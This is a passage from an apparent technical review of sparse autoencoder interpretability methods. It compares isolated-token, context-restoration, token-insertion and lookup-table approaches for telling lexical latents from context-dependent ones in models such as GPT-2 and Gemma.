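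Self-similarity cannot score a single latent either, because the cosine similarity between two positive numbers is always 1. It can be applied to all the latent activations at a position, but it then describes how the whole dictionary responds to a word, not how any one latent does.

Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarity, although they don't have several distinct senses as "bank" does. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's representations vary more because it appears in varied contexts than because it has many meanings. A low firing rate on a common word is therefore weak evidence that the latent responds to one particular sense of the word.

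### Dictionaries that split one word by context

If vectors for common words vary this much, a dictionary can reduce its reconstruction error by giving one word several latents, each for some of the word's contexts. Each of these latents then has a low same-token firing rate, even though at least one of them may fire on every occurrence of the word.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small to reconstruct the activation vector, and "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output. One end-to-end version was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. They drew a map of the layer 6 decoder directions from this version and an ordinary SAE, then read through the latents in several regions of the map.

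In a region for "by" and "from", the ordinary SAE had latents for narrow contexts, such as "led by", "killed by", "Directed by" and "step-by-step", while the end-to-end latents fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. A region for "at" showed the same difference, with ordinary latents for phrases like "announced at" and for "at" in technical text. This suggests that some finer distinctions help reconstruct the vector but matter little for the model's predictions. If so, a low firing rate may reflect the SAE's training method more than how the model treats the word.

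The latent counts are weaker evidence than the descriptions. The ordinary SAE had 31 latents in the "by" region and the end-to-end SAE had 20, but the ordinary SAE also had more working latents, about 26,000 compared with 15,000. As a share of working latents, the two regions are about the same size. A broader measurement is stronger evidence of splitting. Latents in the ordinary SAE pointed in directions closer to those of their nearest neighbours, and Braun and colleagues found that the number of working latents did not explain this.

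*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) later split latents by meaning without enlarging the dictionary. It trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the first one's decoder directions from a few shared parts, and penalised the first SAE when its directions were easy to rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the ordinary dictionary had one latent for "too", while the penalised dictionary had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The penalised dictionary also had three latents for "let", covering suggestions, changes of topic and permission. On Gemma-2-9B, a penalised dictionary had separate latents for baked cookies and browser cookies, and for a sudden flash and Adobe Flash.

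Levinson selected these cases as illustrations and described them from automatic labels, without reporting same-token firing rates. We can still check for a clean split using the published correlations, which measure whether an old latent and a new one tend to fire at the same positions. If two rare latents never fire together, the squares of their correlations with a third latent cannot add up to much more than 1. The sums are 0.90 for "let" and 0.76 for "flash", which is compatible with a clean split. The sum for "too" is 1.14. For the food latent and the first of two web latents for "cookies", it is $0.741^2 + 0.875^2 = 1.31$, so these two must fire together quite often, with a correlation of at least 0.32. They may still differ in strength, but neither is likely to be inactive in all of the other's contexts. Measuring the food latent's firing rate on browser cookies would settle this.

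### Why the activation changes

We can't tell from a firing rate of 50% on "bank" what in the context matters. The latent might respond to a sense of the word, its position in the text or the preceding word. Its activation might also be so close to the threshold that small changes turn the latent on or off.

A word's sense is hard to separate from the word before it because the two are usually correlated. If 8 of the 10 financial banks in the invented corpus follow "the", as do 2 of the other 10, a latent that fires on "the bank" regardless of meaning would fire on 50% of all occurrences, 80% of financial banks and 20% of the rest. It would look like an imperfect version of B. Only four occurrences distinguish it from B: two financial banks without "the", and two other banks with it. Natural text may contain few such cases, so it helps to write examples that pair each sense with each preceding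 word. Many of Braun and colleagues' latents for "by" could be latents for two-word phrases, and this test would show whether the earlier context matters as well.

Position can have a similar effect, because some latents, like those Sun and colleagues describe, track distance from the start of a text. One region of Braun and colleagues' map had 91 latents from the ordinary SAE, many of which seemed to fire only late in the text. If a word tends to occur in opening sentences, such a latent will appear to depend on the word's use. Tian and colleagues cut passages to ten tokens on either side of the activation and report that many latents stopped firing. The cut removed distant context and moved the token closer to the start, so either change could be responsible. One can test for position by keeping the last few sentences the same and varying the amount of text before them, using several different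 texts as padding so that no single subject affects the result.

In the adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues, putting "yellow" before "shovel" adds a meaning, but it also changes the word before the noun and moves the noun one position to the right. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun switched off, and the share grew as the experiment added more adjectives. A control that adds a meaningless word, or swaps one adjective for another, would show how much of the loss comes from meaning.

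A latent may also fail to fire because another latent fires in its place. In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific one does. For example, a latent for "bank" might not fire on "blood bank" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that phrase. Checking which latents turn on when the first one turns off can reveal this. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of their losses, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed similar trends.

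Threshold effects can be detected from the pre-activation, which is the encoder's value before small and negative values become zero. If a latent responds to one sense of a word, its pre-activations on that word should form two groups, one well above the threshold and one well below it. If they form a single group around the threshold, a small change in the threshold will change the firing rate sharply, and the spread of the pre-activations describes the latent better than the firing rate does.

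Bolik and colleagues examined pre-activations for lost latents that had been active in earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% were near zero and only a few were clearly negative. A near-zero pre-activation doesn't show how active a latent was before, since a latent that falls from 20 to 0 ends up in the same range as one that falls from 0.2 to 0. Measuring the drop requires comparing the pre-activation with the latent's activation on the bare noun.

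Some SAE designs add variation of their own. In a TopK dictionary, a latent can switch off because others became stronger, even if its own pre-activation is unchanged. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the same word in the same sentence may activate a latent in one batch and not in another. Levinson avoids this by giving each latent a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. Same-token firing rates for BatchTopK dictionaries need such a threshold because they otherwise depend partly on what else was in the batch.

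## Removing the context, or moving the token into other text

Researchers can change the input to test whether a latent responds to a word or to the subject the word usually appears with, which they can't always determine from a corpus. They remove everything before the token, restore the context a few tokens at a time, or insert the token into text about something else.

### Running every token alone

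Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 Small a start-of-text marker followed by one token, did this for every token in the vocabulary, and recorded which latents fired. In the earlier notation, this isolated-token test measures $g_j(t, \varnothing)$, so it checks directly whether a token is sufficient to turn a latent on. The steps are:

1. For each vocabulary item, build an input that contains only the start marker and that token.
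2. Run the model and read every latent at the second position.
3. For each latent, list the tokens that activate it, in order of strength.
4. Check whether the latent also fires on those tokens in ordinary text.

The test takes little compute because one scan covers every latent in a dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts about 512,000 positions for a full scan. The corpus Neuronpedia uses for the same model has 4.7 million.

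The start marker matters because many models rely on it, and Dooms and Wilhelm point out that removing it disrupts these models in strange ways. Without the marker, the tested token would be the first in the text, and the test would mostly measure the extreme activations at that position.

In a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, 76% of the latents activated on at least one isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent in longer text. The isolated token that activated a latent most strongly was a match for 39% of these latents (30% of all latents), and at least one isolated token was a match for 66% (50% of all latents).

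The matches are better evidence than the 76%, because each latent was tested on more than 50,000 isolated tokens. Even a latent that fired at random, with a 1 in 50,000 chance on each token, would have a 63% chance of responding to at least one. Dooms and Wilhelm also warn that a weak activation may not mean the latent has detected anything, and they recommend a minimum threshold.

They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, which is within the range of the matches. Almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences, so the two groups overlap. They also described the first 21 latents in the dictionary by hand. Nine (43%) responded to a single token, and another four responded to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Including those four raises the share to 62%, though 21 latents are too few for a precise estimate.

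It is less clear how many latents need a long context. In Dooms and Wilhelm's paper, the remaining 24% are latents that no single token activates. In their post about the same work, 24% is the share that no short sequence of tokens activates. Both can be true only if every latent that responds to a short sequence also responds to some token alone. This seems unlikely, since some latents probably require a particular pair of words.

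The results also depend on dictionary size. Dooms and Wilhelm compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer, counting only activations above 5. The smallest had little room for latents that represent one token or a small set, medium-sized ones had latents for several tokens each, and the largest had latents for specific tokens. The 35–45% estimate therefore describes one dictionary, and can't be used to infer what share of the model's own features are lexical. The dictionary's design also matters, since the share of latents that any single token activates falls below 5% when a lookup table is added.

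### The default reading of an isolated token

Context still has some influence after it is removed, because the model still has to compute a vector for the token. If "bank" usually means a lender in the model's training text, the vector for an isolated "bank" may resemble the vector for a financial one. Latent B would then fire on it, and the test would give the same result for B as for A. If the vector falls between the two senses, B and a latent for riverside banks might both fail to fire, even though each fires on many occurrences of the word in real text.

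If every training text begins with a start marker, the SAE is trained on the same kind of input that the test uses, because the second token of each text has only the start marker before it. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that the repetition of these short sequences is one reason SAEs learn so many latents for common tokens. However, few texts begin with a word like "dialysis", so for most of the vocabulary the isolated token is still unusual input.

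Position can also affect the result. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in GPT-2 Small that is active at about 35% of positions and, excluding the first position, responds more strongly the closer a token is to the start of the text. Such a latent should be strongest in the isolated-token test, whatever the token, so it is easy to recognise by its response to thousands of unrelated tokens. A latent that requires both a certain word and a late position is harder to recognise, because it will not respond to any token in isolation and will therefore seem to depend only on context.

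Liu and colleagues found a latent in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B that none of the 255,994 isolated tokens activated. When they put "Despite" between the start marker and each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The latent therefore depends on context, but it also depends on the current token, because more than 99.9% of the vocabulary did not activate it even after "Despite". So a latent can depend on the current token even if no isolated token activates it.

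Another latent in the same layer gave different results in isolation and in ordinary text. In Neuronpedia's 45 examples, it fired mostly on "the". In isolation, it responded to 22 tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest was "InThe", written as one token, and others were Italian words such as "nella", which means "in the". The latent most likely responds to the meaning "in the". English text usually needs two tokens for this, so "the" activates the latent only after "in", while "InThe" and "nella" express it in one. The isolated-token test alone would suggest a latent for Italian words, and the corpus examples alone would suggest a latent for "the".

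Liu and colleagues compared how well corpus examples and isolated tokens predict the behaviour of 100 latents. A language model described each latent using either corpus examples or isolated tokens, then wrote prompts that should activate the latent if the description was right. On the first attempt, 84% of the prompts based on corpus examples activated the latent, compared with 68% of those based on isolated tokens. Isolated tokens are therefore useful but weaker evidence of what a latent does in text.

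Testing each token in several short frames, such as after "The", makes the result less dependent on a single unusual input. For one latent, the programming keyword "endforeach" was the strongest token in five of the six frames tested and the second strongest in the other, with activations between 23 and 33. This consistency is much better evidence that the latent is lexical than one response after a start marker would be.

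### Restoring the context a few tokens at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm also measured how much context a latent needs. They took the example that activated the latent most strongly and kept only the start marker and the $n$ tokens ending where the activation peaked. Starting from $n=1, they increased $n$ and recorded when the activation first became positive and when it first came within 10% of the original maximum. They included only latents with a maximum activation above 10.

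The two criteria can give different answers, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the strongest example is "She paid the money into the bank". The table compares latents A and B with a graded latent like the one described earlier, which activates at 2 on riverside banks and 3 on financial ones.

| Text after the start marker | $n$ | A | B | Graded latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
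| the bank | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| into the bank | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| money into the bank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| She paid the money into the bank | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |

A meets both criteria at $n=1$ and B meets both at $n=4$. The graded latent is positive at $n=1$ but doesn't reach 90% of its maximum, which is 2.7, until $n=4$. The word alone turns this latent on, but its strength depends on the context. It matches A on the first criterion and B on the second, so both criteria are needed to distinguish it from A and B.

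A slight activation meets the first criterion, even if it has nothing to do with why the latent fires strongly in the full text. The second criterion depends on one extreme value, which might come from an unusual passage. Dooms and Wilhelm use 90% of the maximum instead of the full value to reduce this problem.

Short suffixes were enough to produce a positive activation in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, while latents in layer 10 more often needed longer ones. Short suffixes may often be enough because, in a related measurement, the model's vector for the last three tokens alone was generally close to its vector for the full text at every layer. But Dooms and Wilhelm stress that the model predicts the next token much less accurately from the shortened text, so the small remaining difference between the vectors still affects its predictions, and a latent could depend on that difference.

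The smallest $n$ can overstate how much context the latent uses. Some latents fire only if the current token has already appeared in the text, and Dooms and Wilhelm list one in a dictionary they trained. If the previous appearance was 30 tokens earlier, the test gives $n=31$, although the 29 tokens in between may be irrelevant.

A longer suffix can also turn a latent off again, as added adjectives did in the experiment by Bolik and colleagues. Plotting the activation at every $n$ would show such reversals, which can't be seen from a single number.

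Shortening the text also moves the token closer to the start, so this test needs the same check for position, with unrelated text as padding. The result can also depend on which example is tested. E's strongest example is always on "bank", so the test gives $n=1$, but on any other word E needs enough context to show that the text is medical. Repeating the test on examples with weaker activations would reveal that dependence on context.

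### Inserting a latent's strongest tokens into other text

Ma and colleagues developed a test that replaces the context instead of removing it. They took the tokens that most strongly activated a latent in reasoning text and inserted them into ordinary web text. If the latent tracks reasoning, a few inserted tokens should have little effect on it.

For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they tested up to 100 candidate reasoning latents in five steps:

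1. Rank tokens by the latent's mean activation on them in the reasoning text, as for token concentration. Rank two-token and three-token sequences in the same way.
2. Take 500 web passages of up to 64 tokens and record the latent's highest activation anywhere in each passage.
3. Insert some of the top-ranked tokens into 500 web passages and record the highest activation again.
4. Compute the effect size.
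5. Repeat with other ways of inserting tokens, and keep the largest effect.

The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Ma and colleagues used eight insertion strategies. Four inserted three single tokens at the start of the passage, throughout it, in place of random words, or as a comma-separated list. The other four inserted two-token or three-token sequences, some of them chosen to keep the words that usually come before the target token.

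A latent counts as token-driven if its largest $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 to 0.8, weakly token-driven from 0.2 to 0.5, and context-dependent below 0.2. The classes also have significance requirements, but these make no difference in practice because a $d$ of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002 with 500 passages in each group.

The table combines the layers and both reasoning datasets for each model. One dataset contains mathematics problems and the other general questions.

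| Model | Latents tested | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 600 | 53% | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 600 | 37% | 11% | 19% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 36% | 13% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 32% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 7% | 6% | 31% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 2% | 13% | 36% | 51% |

Ma and colleagues report a range of 45% to 90% for all 22 configurations, but this is correct only for the 14 main ones, which cover the first three models in the table. Six more cover the other models, and two repeat one of the main configurations with different rules for choosing candidates. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%.

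The headline figure also counts weak effects. If only medium and large effects count, the range is 29% to 75% for the main configurations and 8% to 20% for the two Gemma-2 models. The Gemma-2 models therefore provide much less evidence that single words drive the candidates, although the headline range makes their results look similar.

### How strong a response the thresholds require

The thresholds are easier to interpret for a latent that never fires in the original passages. Suppose inserting tokens turns it on in a fraction $q$ of passages, always at the same strength. The means then differ by $q$ times that strength, and the effect size is

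$$d = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2q}{1-q}}.$$

This latent counts as weakly token-driven if the inserted tokens activate it in 2% of passages, and as fully token-driven if they activate it in 24%. A latent can therefore count as fully token-driven even if it stays inactive in about three quarters of passages. Latent B would count as fully token-driven if the surrounding text gave an inserted "bank" its financial sense a quarter of the time, even though whether B fires depends on context.

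The thresholds can also miss a purely lexical latent if its word is already in nearly every baseline passage. This should be rare among the selected candidates, because for a latent with constant strength it happens only when the word appears in more than 98% of passages.

For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics dataset, the mean activation was 417 in web text, 550 after insertion and 558 in reasoning text. Ma and colleagues conclude that insertion reproduces the activations associated with reasoning. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests a weaker effect. A few latents with very large activations could account for most of the agreement between the means.

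### Where the latent fires

Recording only the highest activation in a passage does not show which token the latent fired on. Every token after an inserted word can receive information from that word through attention. In real text, the top-ranked tokens for latent D might be "dialysis", "biopsy" and "tumour". Putting these at the start of a passage about football could make the model treat the next few words as medical text, and D might fire on those words. The test would then misclassify D as token-driven, although D does not depend on the current token.

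In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compare the strategies, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of latents. They take this as evidence that the tokens' presence alone is usually enough. But this strategy also lets the inserted tokens affect more later positions than the other strategies do.

Even a response on the inserted word doesn't prove that the latent is lexical, because a latent for a concept may well fire on the concept's name. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) reports evidence of this in SAEs trained on attention-head outputs. The training text described things without naming them, as in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each of four animal classes, the paper compares the 32 latents most active on the class name with the 32 that fired most often on the descriptions. The two lists shared 15 latents for mammals,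 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles.

These SAEs were trained without the class names, so the shared latents can't simply have memorised those words. But some may respond to every animal description. Comparing the name "fish" with descriptions of birds would show how many of the shared latents are specific to a class. Saurez and colleagues studied attention outputs, so the overlap could differ in the residual stream.

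Recording the activation at every position would resolve much of the ambiguity. If a latent fires on the inserted "dialysis" and on the ordinary words that follow, it responds to context. If it fires only on "dialysis", it could be a latent for the word or for the concept. Inserting terms with related meanings that were not on the ranked list, such as "kidney machine", would help show which. Inserting unrelated words of similar frequency would show how much of the response comes from disrupting the text.

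### Keeping the strongest of eight results

Using the largest of eight effects makes a positive result more likely, but little of that increase is due to chance. With 500 passages in each group, if the true effect were zero, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a single strategy would reach 0.2 by chance less than once in a thousand times. The chance that at least one of the eight would do so is below 1%.

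The bigger problem is that the strategies test different things. Suppose a latent fires on "us" only after "let". Inserting "us" alone doesn't activate it, but inserting "let us" does. Because only the largest effect counts, the latent is classified as token-driven even though it depends on the preceding word. This suits Ma and colleagues' purpose, since a latent for "let us" doesn't track reasoning either. But measuring dependence on the current token requires separate results for single tokens and longer sequences.

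Ma and colleagues tested latents that already distinguished reasoning text from web text. They selected these latents by their highest activation in each passage, so one strong response to a word like "wait" was enough to give a passage a high value. The percentages therefore describe latents that researchers might mistake for reasoning latents, not the share of lexical latents in the whole dictionary.

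### Counterexamples written by a language model

A latent that passes the insertion test might still respond to a phrase or style that three inserted tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore examined up to 20 context-dependent latents from each configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each latent's strongest tokens and examples, then asked it to guess what the latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample.

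The model had up to ten rounds to find three examples each of two kinds of text. The first kind fit the guessed pattern but contained no reasoning, and an example counted if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second kind was a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model then judged whether the latent tracked reasoning, and in the main experiments it concluded that none of the 248 latents did.

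The published examples show patterns that the insertion test missed. One latent responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including instructions for packing china and ironing shirts. Another responded to first-person planning with phrases like "First, I need to", but not to a paraphrase that described the same steps impersonally. Latents like these can depend on context in the strict sense that no single token reliably activates them, and still respond more to wording than to reasoning.

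The complete rejection is less conclusive than it sounds. Ma and colleagues count some debatable passages as free of reasoning, such as one in which the writer plans a critique of a novel step by step. The procedure also searches until it finds enough failures, and few latents respond perfectly to anything. For example, Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script repeatedly missed a common prefix, so such a search could probably find Arabic text that doesn't activate it. Running the same procedure on latents for well-defined subjects, such as DNA sequences, would show whether any latent can pass.

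## Adding a per-token lookup table to the dictionary

The tests so far identify which latents in an existing dictionary depend on the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm instead changed the dictionary to reduce the need for lexical latents. Their Tokenized SAE includes a lookup table with one learned vector per token type, and adds that vector to the reconstruction wherever the token occurs. Comparing dictionaries with and without the table indicates how much of the latents' contribution a fixed vector per token can replace.

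The idea came partly from the finding that, in three layers of GPT-2 Small, an ordinary public SAE reconstructed isolated tokens more accurately the more common they were. This suggested that the SAE had memorised the common ones. A table can store those vectors without using any latents.

### The design

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, and the decoder gains one term:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

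Here $t$ is the current token and $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is its row in the table. The table adds the same vector for "bank" in every context, and the latents supply the rest of the reconstruction. In effect, the table is a set of 50,257 extra latents for GPT-2, with exactly one active at each position and always at the same strength. The table is needed to reconstruct the full vector, but not to read the latents' activations.

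Each row starts from the vector that the model produces for the token alone after a start marker, as in the isolated-token test. An ordinary SAE often starts with its encoder set to the transpose of its decoder, so that it roughly reproduces its input from the beginning. If the table also started at full strength, the two together would overshoot. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore divide the reconstruction between them with a parameter $\alpha$:

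$$W_{\text{lookup}}(t) = \alpha\, x_{\text{alone}}(t), \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1-\alpha)\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

Every value of $\alpha$ they tried beat an ordinary SAE, and 0.5 worked well throughout.

The table also needs a higher learning rate, because training adjusts a row only when its token occurs. Dooms and Wilhelm used 0.01 for the table and 0.0001 for everything else. They had expected that multiplying the rate by the number of active latents per position would be enough, but higher rates worked better. This may be because rows are used much less often than latents. With 30 of 12,288 latents active at each position, the average latent is active once in 410 positions, while the average row is used once in 50,257. The ratio is about 120, close to the 100-fold increase they chose.

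The table adds 3–5% to the training time, but it takes a lot of memory. In GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 12,288 latents has about 19 million parameters, and the table adds another 39 million, which triples the total. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping rows only for the more common tokens, though they haven't tested how this affects the results.

### A table of means as a measurement

Suppose the table had to reconstruct the activation vectors alone, without any latents. For each token type, the best row would be the vector $v$ that minimises the summed squared error over the type's occurrences:

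$$\sum_{i:\,t_i=t} \lVert x_i - v \rVert^2$$

This sum is smallest when $v$ is the mean of the vectors $x_i$. A table of means therefore removes all the between-token variance and leaves all the within-token variance. For whole vectors, the share of the variance it removes is what Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured.

The same reasoning applies to a single latent. If a lookup table stores the latent's mean activation on each token type, subtracting that mean leaves a fraction $1-\eta^2$ of the latent's variance. The table shows how much variance would remain for each of the five invented latents.

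| Latent | Share left over | What remains after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| A: every "bank" | 0 | Nothing |
| B: financial "bank" | 0.505 | +0.5 on financial "bank", −0.5 on every other "bank" |
| C: ten number words | 0 | Nothing |
| D: medical text | 1 | +0.9 in medical text, −0.1 elsewhere |
| E: strong on "bank", weak in medical text | 0.044 | Nothing on "bank"; on other words, +0.9 in medical text, −0.1 elsewhere |

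The table makes A and C redundant, because one number per token type reproduces them exactly. It only shifts D by a constant. B loses half its variance, but the remainder still separates financial banks from the rest. E loses almost all its variance, but its remainder is identical to D's remainder on words other than "bank". The remaining share of variance can therefore be small even though it contains all of a latent's dependence on context.

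### Why the trained table differs from a table of means

A Tokenized SAE learns its table together with the latents, so the best row is no longer the mean. Suppose the dictionary has to reproduce only what latent B adds to the vector. If the table supplies the mean of 0.5 on "bank", it is too low on the ten financial occurrences and too high on the other ten. Latents cannot have negative activations, so correcting both errors takes two latents with opposite directions, one or the other active on every "bank". If the table supplies 0 instead, B alone is enough and is active at only ten positions. A value of 1 works equally well if a latent subtracts the excess on the ten non-financial occurrences.

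In this simplified case, keeping the number of active latents small favours storing the latent's most common value on each token in the table, rather than its mean. If a latent fired at strength 1 on 18 of a word's 20 occurrences, the table would supply 1 and a new latent would fire on the other two. For E, the table would supply 10 on "bank" and 0 on every other token. The remaining latent would fire in medical text on every word except "bank", so it would be almost identical to D.

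The rows' starting values also matter because training does not move them far. The median cosine similarity between a trained row and its isolated-token vector is 0.91, and rows for rare tokens get few updates. An isolated token is unusual input, so its vector may be far from the token's mean. Dooms and Wilhelm mention starting from per-token means instead, but they have not tested this rigorously, and they expect isolated tokens to give a less noisy baseline.

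To track the balance between table and latents, Dooms and Wilhelm estimated how much of the isolated-token vector each trained row contained. It was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2, 0.5 in the later ones, and 0.40–0.45 in Pythia-1.4B. These numbers depend on where training began, so they are not a reliable measure of the token's share of the activation. With one starting value of $\alpha$, the estimate might end at 0.3, while with another it would rise towards 0.5 and the reconstruction would be better.

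Training barely changes the rows' directions, but it makes them much better at identifying tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm took the vector at the last position of a 128-token prompt and found the row with the highest cosine similarity to it. Between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, the closest trained row belonged to the prompt's exact last token in 88–98% of cases, compared with 35–77% for the isolated-token vectors the rows started from.

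### Reconstruction and training speed

On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm found that tokenized dictionaries needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. This suggests that one fixed vector per token can replace about a quarter of the latents active at a typical position. The 25% figure doesn't count the vector from the table. With a baseline of 30 active latents, a 25% reduction leaves 22.5, and counting the vector brings the total to 23.5, which is still a reduction of about 22%.

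In the ReLU version of this comparison, an error kept the table at its starting values during training. The paper reports this error only for the ReLU version, but it may have affected others. A comment on the released files describes the tables in three sets of runs as fixed at twice the isolated-token vectors, and one of those sets is named "pareto-sweep", which matches the comparison of sparsity and reconstruction. Fixed tables should perform worse than trained ones, so the error would tend to make the 25% an underestimate.

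Tokenized TopK dictionaries also trained faster, reaching the final reconstruction quality of ordinary ones in between a sixth and a tenth of the training across layers 5 to 11. Much of this speed-up probably arises because the table contains useful token vectors before training begins, while an ordinary SAE has to learn them. The speed-up is therefore a practical advantage, but it is weak evidence of how many latents in a fully trained dictionary are lexical.

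Dooms and Wilhelm also tried three of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose, as a fraction of the original loss.

| Layer | Ordinary TopK | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The absolute benefit is about 0.03 in each layer, but the relative benefit shrinks with depth, as one would expect if context accounts for more of the vector in later layers. These dictionaries trained on only 70 million tokens, compared with about 300 million for the main GPT-2 experiment, and a short run favours whichever method learns faster. However, Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign that the ordinary dictionaries were catching up.

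### Fewer latents for single tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm also tested whether the lookup table changes the latents, since better reconstruction alone doesn't show this. They ran every token in isolation through the tokenized dictionaries for layer 8 and found that fewer than 5% of the latents activated on any single token. The result held for all the tokenized dictionaries they compared, including one whose table was left untrained, so even the table's starting vectors seem to remove most of the need for latents that activate on single tokens.

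The lower figure is not fully comparable with the 76% in a public dictionary for the same layer, because the 76% includes weak activations, while the experiment that produced the lower figure was designed to count strong ones. The two dictionaries also differ in size and training.

Dead latents, which never fire on any input, also lower the percentage because they count as non-lexical. In the tokenized dictionaries for layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, between 10% and 50% of latents were dead, with fewer in the later layers. This was about one to two times as many as in ordinary TopK dictionaries. If 30% of latents are dead, 5% of all latents is 7% of the working ones. The difference is small here, but comparisons between dictionaries should use working latents only.

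The shortest-suffix test avoids both problems because it compares tokenized dictionaries with similarly trained ordinary ones and includes only latents that fire strongly on some text. With the table, fewer latents needed only the current token, and more latents needed a suffix of each length above two tokens. The encoder directions were also much less similar to the vectors of isolated tokens than in an ordinary dictionary with identical training.

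Latents with longer suffixes aren't necessarily abstract. Dooms and Wilhelm describe 26 latents from a tokenized dictionary, mostly the first ones by index, and place only one, for film plots, in the category of overall themes. Several others respond to a token together with a nearby one, such as "that" after "shown", "found" or "revealed". Four respond to parts of words. Another latent, which they picked out as interesting, fires on "board", "Board", "Commission" and "Council". It appears to be lexical in the same way as C, so the table reduces the incentive to learn such latents but doesn't prevent the dictionary from learning them.

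Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. They scored complexity from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for a pattern without exceptions.

| Dictionary | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 dictionary | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
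| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The table raised complexity in both pairs, by 1.8 and 1.3 points. But the public dictionary scored 1.4 points higher than the ordinary ReLU dictionary, and neither has a table. Differences in size and training can therefore matter as much as the table. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary because the samples are small.

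### The dispute over size

A lookup table for GPT-2 adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary that may have only 12,288 latents. An ordinary dictionary with that many more latents would also reconstruct better, so the table's gains might come from its size rather than from tying vectors to tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm trained dictionaries of several sizes. In a discussion below their post, Dooms reported that a tokenized dictionary with 8 latents per dimension of the vector beat an ordinary one with 64 (*All of tdooms's Comments + Replies*). But the larger dictionary had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster near the end of training. A bug had also left the tables in these runs untrained, although Dooms added results for working tables to the comparison.

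The commenter Logan Riggs proposed a stricter test. It would compare an ordinary dictionary that has 80 latents per dimension and 30 active at a time with a tokenized one that has 8 per dimension and 29 active, since the table's vector counts as the thirtieth. Both would train on 300 million tokens. If the tokenized dictionary performed better, that would be a solid argument for the table. If the two performed equally well, the tokenized dictionary would still train faster and have about 50,000 vectors whose triggers are already known. If the tokenized dictionary performed worse, that would suggest that one vector per token is a poor constraint, because an ordinary dictionary can share latents between tokens.

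An ordinary latent needs two vectors, an encoder direction and a decoder direction, while a row in the lookup table needs only one. A comparison of dictionary sizes therefore depends on whether one counts vectors or entries (latents and table rows).

| Dictionary | Latents | Table rows | Directions available to the decoder | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized, 8 per dimension | 6,144 | 50,257 | 56,401 | 48 million |
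| Ordinary, 64 per dimension | 49,152 | 0 | 49,152 | 75 million |
| Ordinary, 80 per dimension | 61,440 | 0 | 61,440 | 94 million |

Riggs put the largest dictionary at about 56,000 latents, but 80 latents per dimension gives 61,440. About 73 per dimension would match the size of the tokenized dictionary. In the comparison Dooms reported, the tokenized dictionary had 15% more directions than the dictionary it beat, but about a third fewer learned parameters.

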